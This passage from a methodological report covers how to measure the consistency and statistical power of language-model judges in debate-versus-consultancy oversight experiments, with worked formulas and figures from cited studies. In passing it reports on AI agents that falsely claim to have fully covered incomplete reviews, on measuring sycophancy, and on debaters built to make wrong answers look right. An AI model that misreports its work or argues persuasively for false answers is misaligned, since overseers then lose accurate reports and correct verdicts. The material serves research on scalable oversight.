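
Consistency also depends on the task. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times on the same material. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench conversations, it fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations.

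The judges studied by Norman and colleagues were more consistent. The study collected about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero, and had 16 of its 21 models repeat each judgment three to five times. Average test–retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself across runs, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

The best evidence on a recent frontier model comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 read records of 774 incomplete reviews by AI agents and decided whether each agent had admitted that its review was incomplete, left this out, or claimed to have covered everything. It judged each record eight times on identical input. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the records, and the mean flip rate was 2.3%. Most of the disagreement was over whether an agent had omitted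 the gap or denied it.

Other recent figures come from smaller checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a judge called Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 pairs. A second judge, Jev, changed its verdict at least once in five passes on about 3% of pairs, all of them pairs to which it gave nearly even odds. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), repeated passes by the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b differed on 12% of verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 changed its verdict on only 1.5% and 0.9% of pairs in two benchmarks when the order of the answers was reversed. Random changes would also show up in this test, so GPT-6 is presumably very consistent on that material.

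Newer models are not necessarily more consistent judges. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to as much as 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the larger model. On the comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed at all, its flip rate was around 40%.

Individual outcomes can change often between identical runs while the overall score barely moves. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts with nothing altered. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the aggregate score moved by about one point because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A stable accuracy figure therefore doesn't show that the individual verdicts are stable, which matters if a team wants to train on them or inspect the items that a protocol got wrong.

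No published debate or consultancy experiment seems to report a flip rate or an ICC for repeated verdicts on fixed transcripts. Khan and colleagues found a four-point gain from majority voting, but that does not show how often their judge flipped or on which transcripts. The 2.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 may be too optimistic a guess for these experiments, since debaters try to make the wrong answer look right and the weaker judges have more trouble telling it from the right one. A pilot can replace this guess with a measurement in only 400 calls.

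### Averaging repeated judgments

Averaging removes some of the judge's noise. If a team averages *K* judgments of each transcript, the variance between transcripts stays the same and the variance within them shrinks to *σ*²<sub>within</sub>/*K*. Putting this into the definition of the ICC gives the *Spearman–Brown formula* for the reliability of the average:

ICC<sub>*K*</sub> = *K* × ICC / [1 + (*K* − 1) × ICC]

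GPT-4o-mini's scores in Yagubyan's experiment have an ICC of 0.575, so the average of five judgments has a reliability of 5 × 0.575 / (1 + 4 × 0.575) = 2.875/3.3, or about 0.87. Two judgments give 0.73 and ten give 0.93, so most of the gain comes from the first few judgments. The formula assumes that the errors in different judgments are unrelated. An error the judge makes every time is part of *σ*²<sub>between</sub>, so averaging more judgments doesn't remove it.

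Spearman–Brown applies to averages, not majority votes. Yagubyan drew smaller sets of trials from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 trials to reach 95%. If every task had the same 13.6% flip rate, three trials would have been enough. More were needed because the judge had no settled verdict on a few tasks, where its decisions were close to a coin toss. For the 15 less stable tasks, 15 trials gave a 90% match and even 50 did not reach 95%.

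Taking a majority vote also changes what the study measures. In the invented pilot, single verdicts are right 60% of the time, but the majority verdict is right on four of six transcripts, or 67%. Haldar and Hockenmaier replaced single runs with the majority of three and found gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points on a score that weights both labels equally. An experiment's plan should specify whether the result concerns a judge that decides once or by majority vote, and use the same rule for both protocols.

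### Splitting the variation by source

An ICC divides the variance in two. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, divides it into as many parts as the design allows. For a debate experiment, with verdicts scored 1 or 0, it treats each verdict as a sum:

verdict = mean + item + transcript + judge + (judge × item) + (judge × transcript) + repetition

Every term except the mean has its own variance, and these variances add up to the variance of a single verdict. The judge term covers differences in overall accuracy between judges. The judge × item term covers cases where one judge finds an item hard and another finds it easy, and the judge × transcript term does the same for particular debates. The repetition term covers the variation that remains when the same judge rereads the same transcript.

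A pilot with only one transcript per item cannot separate the variance due to items from the variance due to transcripts. Suppose that a judge is right 70% of the time, so a verdict has a variance of 0.21, and that 0.08 of this comes from items, 0.05 from transcripts and 0.08 from repetition. Repeated judgments of one transcript per item would give an ICC of (0.08 + 0.05)/0.21 = 0.62, but the correlation between verdicts on two different debates about the same item is only 0.08/0.21 = 0.38. To detect this difference, a team needs at least two transcripts for some of its items. Otherwise, it would attribute to the items variation that came from the debaters.

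With one judge, all the judge terms are invisible as well. Kishore shows how much this can hide, in the invented ratings of 120 pieces of writing. Five runs of the same model with the same prompt had a median alpha of 0.93. The variance was 1.089 between pieces of writing and 0.108 between runs, but there was also 0.052 from prompts that ranked the pieces differently, 0.154 from models that did so, and 0.072 from particular combinations of prompt and model. The reliability of a single rating as a measure of what other models and prompts would say is therefore

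1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

Five runs of one model raise this to 0.78, while one run from each of three models raises it to 0.87 with fewer calls. Comparing only runs gave 0.93 because that method counted quirks of the model and prompt as real differences between the pieces of writing.

A small pilot cannot estimate all these terms well. Kishore's 95% interval for the variance due to differences in strictness between models is wide, from 0.02 to 4.14, because it is based on only three models. The repetition term is much easier to estimate, since every repeated judgment contributes to it.

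### Consistent and wrong

In the invented pilot, the judge gave the same wrong verdict on transcript 4 all five times, a flip rate of zero. This is to be expected when a debater finds a genuine but misleading quotation and the opponent fails to answer it, because the judge reads the same argument each time and is misled each time. In Yagubyan's calculations, verdicts that differ from the majority count as "incorrect", but the tasks had no answer key and the majority may be wrong.

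Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly consistent but strongly biased by the order of the answers. A judge can be both because a rule such as "choose the first answer" is easy to apply consistently. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of all the judges, 0.992, but the rate at which it chose the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 12.5 points. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B had a kappa of only 0.29 with the correct answers.

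In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. The correlation with the average of nine human raters was 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. The raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings cannot explain the low correlations. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

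Voting does little to correct errors like these. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the smallest Qwen 3 model was right on 46.3% of a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Taking the majority of three votes raised this to 47.5%, and five votes raised it to 48.2%. The correlation between repeated votes from Qwen 3 models on these comparisons was at least 0.94, so the extra votes added very little information.

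Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three judges with human votes on 2,351 pairs of responses. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs. If their disagreements had been unrelated, this would have happened on only 3.5%. Each pair had only one human vote, and some of those votes were probably wrong, so the 15.8% figure overstates how often the judges shared an error. Debate experiments have an answer key, so researchers can measure shared errors directly by counting the transcripts that every judge gets wrong.

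### Why a reliability coefficient does not give a study's power

A high ICC can go with an imprecise estimate of accuracy. A judge with a 70% chance of being right on every item often changes its verdict when it judges an item again, and its ICC is 0 because its accuracy doesn't differ between items. A judge that is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest has an ICC of 1. With five judgments on each of 50 items, the standard error of the accuracy is 2.9 points for the first judge (a design effect of 1) and 6.5 points for the second (a design effect of 5).

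The choice of material can change a coefficient just as much. In Yagubyan's experiment, the variance of repeated scores was about 0.36 within a response and 0.44 between responses, so differences between responses accounted for 55% of the total variance. The between-response variance was small because nearly all the responses were good. If it had been 4 and the same judges had been just as erratic, that share would have been 92%.

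*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with a coefficient that measures how consistently a ten-point checklist ranks a set of answers. The coefficient was 0.52 for both Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and the error-free answer key. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

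Anand's data allow a direct comparison between a reliability coefficient and the smallest difference a test can detect. Nine judges scored the outputs of dozens of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 5. For a test with 30 items, one judge and one run, Anand calculated how reliably the systems would be ranked and how far apart two systems would have to score for the difference to be distinguished from noise.

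| Set of items | Reliability | Smallest detectable difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| MT-Bench | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Items selected to separate systems | 0.70 | 1.24 |

MT-Bench has the lowest reliability, but the smallest difference it can detect is half as large as the smallest the selected items can detect. Reliability rises when the systems differ more, while the smallest detectable difference depends only on the noise. Anand therefore reports the smallest detectable difference as the main result. Its estimate was also more certain, with an interval of about ±7%, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than ±100%.

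The power of a protocol comparison also depends on how much the difference between protocols varies from item to item, which each protocol's ICC does not measure. Suppose that, under each protocol, the judge is right about 70% of the time with an ICC of 0.57, and the team averages five judgments on each of the same 50 items. If an item's difficulty after a debate is unrelated to its difficulty after a consultancy, the standard error of the protocol effect is 7.4 points. If the judge's accuracy on each item has a correlation of 0.9 between protocols, the standard error is only 3.5 points, because the item differences largely cancel.

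Psychologists call a related problem the *reliability paradox*. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) refers to research on why experimental effects that replicate well can produce unreliable difference scores for individuals. When nearly everyone responds to a treatment by about the same amount, the average effect is easy to detect, but the reliability coefficient is low because people's responses vary so little. Similarly, if debate helped by 5 points on every item, the average effect would be easy to detect, but the reliability of differences between items would be low.

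The useful results of a pilot are therefore the variances themselves, in units of accuracy, and the correlation between the two protocols across items. A pilot can estimate that correlation because it uses the same items for both protocols, although 20 items will give only a rough estimate.

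## Setting temperature, answer order and prompt wording

The variances measured in a pilot apply only to the settings it used. Temperature, answer order and prompt wording can all change how often a judge contradicts itself. Some of these choices also change what the judge's accuracy means, and a poor choice can reverse the result of a comparison.

### How temperature changes a judge's verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and software converts the logits into probabilities:

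P(token *i*) = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*)

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. When a judge answers with one of two letters, an option with probability *p* at temperature 1 has probability *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / [*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>] at temperature *T*. A judge with a 60% chance of choosing A at temperature 1 therefore chooses A 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 88% of the time at 0.2. At temperature zero the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

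In an experiment by Yagubyan, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 tasks, with a 50% flip rate on one of them. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. But the order of the two responses was apparently still random, and a judge that always picked the first response would then have a 50% flip rate even if it were deterministic. The comparison also slightly overstates the drop, because each task had 10 trials at temperature 0 and 50 at temperature 1, and observed flip rates are lower with fewer trials.

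Lowering a judge's temperature makes its scores more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 responses five times at three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the average scores tracked the known level of sycophancy equally well at all three. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's average marking error on 1,151 questions hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8.

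A low temperature does not make different judges agree. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that correlations between scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini judges barely changed across 11 temperatures and rarely exceeded 0.80, even at temperature zero.

### Why temperature zero can still give different verdicts

Hosted models often give different verdicts on the same transcript even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini as a judge in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, with temperature zero and a fixed seed for the random number generator. The judge's scores still varied over ten runs, and OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs under these settings. The standard deviation across three judge models was two to four times as large as the standard deviation across runs.

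The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that unpredictable timing among a graphics chip's many cores is not the main reason the order varies, though people often assume it is. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time.

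The logits for a transcript can depend slightly on how busy the server is, because the server processes requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit matters when two tokens are almost tied for the highest logit. If a different token is chosen, the rest of the reply continues from different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". In a smaller test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the reply to one prompt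 changed from the 58th token onwards when the server processed eight copies together, but batches of 32 and 128 copies produced the same reply as the prompt run alone.

A judge that answers with one letter will change its verdict only if the two letters are nearly tied in probability, but a judge that writes out its reasoning has hundreds of near-ties between possible next tokens, and its output can change at any of them.

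Teams that run an open-weight judge on their own hardware can prevent the problem. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Fixing the seed is not a substitute because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed controls the random draw and has no effect on differences in the logits.

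Users of a hosted model don't have this option, and the provider may also change the deployment without telling them. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, say their confidence intervals leave out this source of variation. If a team judged all its debates one week and all its consultancies the next, a change at the provider could look like a protocol effect. Sending the calls for both protocols in random order avoids this. Judging the same few transcripts at the start and end of data collection gives the team a chance to notice a change.

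### Why temperature zero does not add power

Let *q* be the judge's chance of being right on an item, and let *p* be the average of *q* over all items. The variance of one verdict on a randomly drawn item has two parts:

Var(*q*) + E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = (E[*q*²] − *p*²) + (*p* − E[*q*²]) = *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is variation between items and the second is the judge's own randomness. Their sum depends only on *p*, so with one verdict per item, the estimate is no more precise for a judge that always gives the same verdict on an item than for an inconsistent judge with the same accuracy.

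Averaging repeated verdicts on each item reduces only the variance from the judge's randomness, so it helps a judge that samples but not a deterministic one. Suppose *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance from the judge's randomness is 1/6. Miller shows that switching to temperature zero turns every *q* above one half into 1 and every other *q* into 0. This removes the judge's randomness but triples the variance between items to 1/4. With 50 items and one verdict on each, the standard error is 7.1 points at either temperature. With five verdicts per item, it falls to 4.8 points for the judge that samples and stays at 7.1 for the deterministic one.

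Temperature zero can also change the accuracy. In Miller's second example, *q* is spread evenly between one third and 1, so the expected accuracy is 67%. At temperature zero, the accuracy rises to 75%, and the variance between items is about five times as large. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

Lail and Markham measured how much averaging scores from repeated calls helps at each temperature. GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each of about 1,700 prompts and succeeded if the correct response alone got the top score. With one call per response, its accuracy was between 71% and 73% at every temperature. Averaging eight scores per response raised it from 71.7% to 81.5% at temperature 1, but only from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature 0. Gains should be smaller for a debate judge choosing between two answers, because ties counted as errors in this test and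 averaging at temperature 1 cut them from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%.

Temperature zero can reduce noise in a common design where both protocols use the same items and the judge gives one verdict on each. Suppose *q*, the judge's chance of being right on an item, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is the same under both protocols. Sampled verdicts will then differ on about a third of the items by chance, while a deterministic judge's verdicts will not differ. But temperature zero also hides real effects. If debate raises *q* on an item from 60% to 90%, the most likely verdict is correct in both cases, so the improvement doesn't show. Averaging repeated sampled verdicts reduces the noise and keeps the improvement visible.

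### When the choice reverses the ranking

Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of being right on half the items and a 40% chance on the other half under protocol A, and a 60% chance on every item under protocol B. Its expected accuracy is (90 + 40)/2 = 65% under A and 60% under B, so A is better by 5 points. If the judge instead always gives its most likely verdict, it is right on half the items under A and all of them under B, so B is better by 50 points.

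Majority voting moves the results from the first pair of figures towards the second:

| Rule for each item | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, or the average of any number | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority of 5 | 65.4% | 68.3% |
| Majority of 11 | 62.3% | 75.3% |
| Most likely verdict | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Averaging estimates the same quantity however many verdicts the team collects, and more verdicts only make the estimate more precise. Majority voting defines a different judge for each number of votes, so B overtakes A somewhere between three and five votes even though the transcripts are the same.

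The choice of rule depends on how the judge would be used in practice. The average is the relevant figure if each verdict would serve once as a training reward, but if a company would act on the majority of five verdicts, the experiment should test that majority.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, majority voting alone widened debate's lead over consultancy. It raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. They read the fall as further evidence that stronger judges do worse in consultancy. The fall could also have happened because a persuasive consultant pushed the judge's chance of being right below 50%, in which case a majority vote is wrong more often than a single answer.

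The last row of the table describes greedy decoding only for a judge that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Suppose a judge does write out its reasoning and can begin in three ways. One opening has a 40% chance and leads to the first answer, while the other two have a 30% chance each and lead to the second. When sampled, the judge chooses the second answer 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always takes the most likely opening and so returns the first. Accuracy at temperature zero is then neither the expected accuracy nor the accuracy of the most common verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier switched sampling off for two of their judges, and both became less accurate.

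### Reading the verdict's probability directly

Some providers report the probability of each token. A judge that answers with a single letter then needs to read each transcript only once. Khan and colleagues took the log probabilities of the tokens A and B from GPT-4-Turbo and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1:

P(A) = exp(*ℓ*<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(*ℓ*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*ℓ*<sub>B</sub>)]

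With log probabilities of −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B, P(A) is 0.70. If A is correct, the item scores 0.70 instead of 1 or 0. The average of many sampled verdicts would approach this score, so using it directly eliminates the judge's sampling noise. The team has to average the probabilities without rounding them to 1 or 0, because counting every item above 50% as correct would again measure only the most likely verdict.

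Khan and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo badly overconfident. That doesn't matter here, because the score depends on how often the judge would choose A, not on whether its confidence is justified. Position bias is a problem, though, because the judge was still more than 98% confident in about a quarter of the cases where swapping the answers reversed its verdict, so a single reading in one order would have looked nearly certain.

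This method works poorly for a judge that reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge states it. The letter's probability is therefore close to 0 or 1, even if a fresh attempt would reach the opposite conclusion. The team then has to sample complete replies or ask for an answer without reasoning. The second option may lose little accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues told their judges to reason before answering, accuracy either did not change significantly or fell. They suspect that the weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better arguments from the experts. All their judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so a team using a newer judge should check this in its pilot.

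Token probabilities can also change between identical requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats nondeterminism as a shift in these probabilities, which can affect results at any temperature.

### Swapping or randomising the order of answers

Suppose a judge is right after 80% of debates when the correct answer comes first and after 60% when it comes second. With a random order, its expected accuracy is 70%. If the correct answer always came first, the study would report 80%. Now suppose order matters less in consultancy, where the figures are 72% and 68%. Expected accuracy with a random order is still 70%, the same as for debate, but a study that always put the correct answer first would report an 8-point advantage for debate. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often showed more position bias in debate than under other protocols.

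Khan and colleagues judged every debate twice, once with each answer order. Kenton and colleagues tested whether this was worth doubling the number of judgements. Using both orders made no significant difference to mean accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance, so they concluded that randomising the order is sufficient.

The two teams compared different things when they tested one answer order against both. Kenton and colleagues report, from private communication, that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order, so adding the reverse order removed a bias. Kenton and colleagues' single order was already random, so there was no average bias to remove. They also generated new debates for the reverse order, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order on the judge. Khan and colleagues' comparison does, because they showed the judge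 the same debates in both orders.

Randomising the order is therefore enough for a team that collects one verdict per transcript. A team that collects two or more should divide them equally between the orders, which requires no more verdicts than repeating one order. For the debate judge above, the average of two verdicts has a variance of 0.11 if both use the same randomly chosen order, and 0.10 if each uses a different order. The difference is much greater for a strongly biased judge. If the judge is always right when the correct answer comes first and right 40% of the time when it comes second, the variances are 0.15 and 0.06.

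When the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, the item should score one half. Dropping such items would remove mostly hard ones and inflate measured accuracy.

Order can still affect recent judges, especially when the answers are similar in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed 13 models pairs of answers in both orders. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When one model had written all the answers, these figures rose to 25% and 44%. Some of the inconsistency is randomness, because the judges read each pair only once in each order, but the rates hardly changed with temperature. GPT-6 did much better in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, although on different material. Debaters try to make both answers look right, so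 debate transcripts may be closer to the harder pairs, those written by a single model.

### Testing the wording of the prompt

Yagubyan wrote two judge prompts with the same meaning and ran each 20 times on ten tasks. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 judge-task pairs, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Treating the pairs as independent gives a wide 95% interval, from about 11% to 47%, but they are not independent because both judges saw the same ten tasks. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a paraphrase. Without a second run of the first prompt, it is impossible to tell how many of the five majorities would have changed even with the same prompt.

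Feng and colleagues tried several prompts on a small Qwen3 model and found that wording made no material difference to the overall rate of inconsistent verdicts. That rate can stay the same while the verdicts on individual pairs change, so their result is compatible with Yagubyan's.

Changing a prompt's content can have a larger effect than paraphrasing it. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the judge's prompt telling it what to focus on, such as whether the steps of a mathematical argument are correct. GPT-5.4's single-call accuracy rose by 3.0 points overall and by 12.0 points on mathematics.

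Gains of this size could easily distort a protocol comparison, because debate and consultancy need different prompts. If a team spends a week improving its debate prompt and an afternoon on its consultancy prompt, part of the measured effect will come from the extra work. The team should revise both prompts the same number of times, test them on items it will not use in the experiment, and finalize them before collecting data.

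A team can also spread its repeated judgments over several wordings. Six judgments of a transcript could use three wordings in both answer orders, which requires no more judgments than repeating one prompt six times. The average then depends less on any single prompt. If the team reports the protocol effect separately for each wording, readers can see whether it appears under all of them.

### Settings to report

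A reader who wants to repeat an experiment, or to work out which kind of accuracy it measured, needs the following details:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the calls
- the temperature, any other sampling limits, the seed and the amount of reasoning allowed, including any of these that the provider does not let users set
- for a judge on the team's own hardware, the serving software, its version, the type of chip and whether deterministic mode was on
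- the full text of every judge prompt, and how many versions the team tried for each protocol
- how the team ordered the answers and arguments, and the accuracy with the correct answer in each position
- the number of judgments per transcript, and whether the team averaged them, took a majority or read token probabilities
- the rule for tied votes and unreadable replies

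## Calculating how many items and repeated judgments are needed

After fixing the judge's settings, a team can use its pilot results to plan the main experiment. The number of items it needs depends on how much the measured difference between protocols varies from item to item.

### The variance of the protocol effect

Suppose a team compares debate with consultancy on *n* items. Under each protocol, it generates *T* transcripts per item, and the judge gives *K* verdicts on each transcript. For each item, the team subtracts the share of correct verdicts after consultancy from the share after debate. It estimates the protocol effect as the average of these *n* differences, and can derive the variance of this estimate in four steps.

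1. On any one transcript, the judge has some probability *u* of being right. A single verdict has a variance of *u*(1 − *u*), so the average of *K* verdicts has a variance of *u*(1 − *u*)/*K*.
2. Another transcript on the same item would have a different *u*. Averaging over *T* transcripts divides both this variation and the judge's by *T*.
3. The noise in an item's debate result is unrelated to the noise in its consultancy result, so the variances add when the team subtracts one result from the other. Let *V*<sub>transcript</sub> be the variance of *u* between transcripts on the same item, and *V*<sub>judge</sub> the average of *u*(1 − *u*), each summed over both protocols.
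4. Debate helps more on some items than on others, and would do so even with unlimited transcripts and judgments. Let *V*<sub>item</sub>, the item-by-protocol variance, be the variance of this true effect across items. Adding it gives the variance of one item's difference, and averaging over *n* unrelated items divides the total by *n*.

The result is

Var(estimated effect) = [*V*<sub>item</sub> + *V*<sub>transcript</sub>/*T* + *V*<sub>judge</sub>/(*TK*)] / *n*

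*K* divides only the judge variance. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 30 points on half of all items and lowers it by 10 on the rest. The average effect is 10 points and *V*<sub>item</sub> is 0.2², or 0.04. A team that happens to draw too many of the items that debate helps will overestimate the effect, however often the judge votes. Likewise, only new transcripts or new items, not more judgments, can average out the effect of a badly argued debate.

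When both protocols use the same items, an item that is equally hard under both adds nothing to *V*<sub>item</sub>, because its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. If each protocol has its own items, the variances in difficulty under the two protocols add instead.

Miller published the equivalent formula for comparing two models, without the transcript layer, and concluded that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. This advice is based on an example in which each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 questions, but mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. In a second example, with 198 questions and noisy answers, Miller finds that ten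 answers per question instead of one reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With 1/12, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8, which slightly strengthens the case for repetition.

### Estimating the variances from a pilot

Suppose the judge reads each pilot transcript *K*<sub>0</sub> times and is right in a share *p̂* of those readings. Then *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *K*<sub>0</sub>/(*K*<sub>0</sub> − 1) estimates *u*(1 − *u*) for that transcript. The team averages this estimate separately over the debates and the consultancies, then adds the two averages to get *V*<sub>judge</sub>.

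To estimate the remaining variance, the team calculates the variance of the item differences and subtracts *V*<sub>judge</sub>/*K*<sub>0</sub>, the part that comes from the judge's inconsistency. If the differences have a variance of 0.1214 with ten judgments per transcript, and *V*<sub>judge</sub> is 0.214, the remainder is 0.1214 − 0.0214 = 0.10. With one transcript per item, this remainder is *V*<sub>item</sub> + *V*<sub>transcript</sub>.

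To separate them, the team needs two transcripts per protocol for at least some items. For each of these items, it squares the difference in accuracy between the two debates. It then averages the squares, halves the result and subtracts the judge variance for debate divided by *K*<sub>0</sub>. This gives the transcript variance for debate, and the team repeats the calculation for consultancy.

A pilot with 20 items leaves the remainder very uncertain. If the item differences are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.10 runs from about 0.05 to 0.24. With five judgments per transcript, the team would then need between 72 and 220 items to detect a 10-point effect. A cautious team would plan for a value well above 0.10.

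Adding items to the pilot would help more than adding judgments of each transcript. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and tested how well a smaller pilot would have done. Two or three runs on half the problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, hardly worse than the 0.08 from all five runs. For the same reason, *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of capability testing, recommends using at least three phrasings of each question and spending the rest of the budget on more questions. Ten judgments per transcript are useful for studying flip rates, but three judgments on three times as many items are better for planning a sample size, if the budget covers the extra transcripts.

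A team without a pilot can start from a rule of thumb. Wang compared many pairs of models on standard benchmarks, with one answer per question, and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. At 75% accuracy, this is about 0.19. The rule has not been tested on pairs of protocols.

### An illustrative case

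To detect a true effect *δ* with 80% power at the 5% level, the team has to make the standard error small enough. The estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. It lands above that line 80% of the time if *δ* is another 0.84 standard errors higher. So *δ* must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × [*V*<sub>item</sub> + *V*<sub>transcript</sub>/*T* + *V*<sub>judge</sub>/(*TK*)] / *δ*²

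where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. Take one transcript per item and protocol, an item and transcript variance of 0.10 together, and a judge variance of 0.214. To detect an effect of 10 points, the team needs:

- with *K* = 1, 7.85 × 0.314 / 0.01, or about 246 items
- with *K* = 5, 7.85 × 0.143 / 0.01, or about 112 items
- with unlimited judgments, 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.01, or about 78 items

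An effect of 5 points takes four times as many items in each case, because *δ* is squared.

The 0.10 is an assumption, while the 0.214 comes from flip rates that Yagubyan measured. The mean flip rate was 2.9% on the 14 steadier tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. A task with flip rate *f* has a judge variance of *f*(1 − *f*), which gives 0.028 and 0.180 for these two rates. Their average, weighted by the number of tasks, is 0.107, and doubling it for two protocols gives 0.214. This calculation is not in Yagubyan's paper.

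This is a rough upper estimate for that material, because using an average flip rate for each group slightly overstates the variance and Yagubyan's design probably raised the flip rates. But none of the tasks were debates, and a debate judge could be noisier.

A low estimate of judge variance comes from Ayyagari, who measured a flip rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard of 4.9% overall and about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all. Those comparisons would then be about 12% of the total, which gives a judge variance of 0.12 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.03 per protocol and 0.06 for two. The table gives the number of items needed at both levels of noise, with *T* = 1 and the other variances still at 0.10.

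| Judge noise | *K* | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.214) | 1 | 110 | 246 | 986 | 2,738 |
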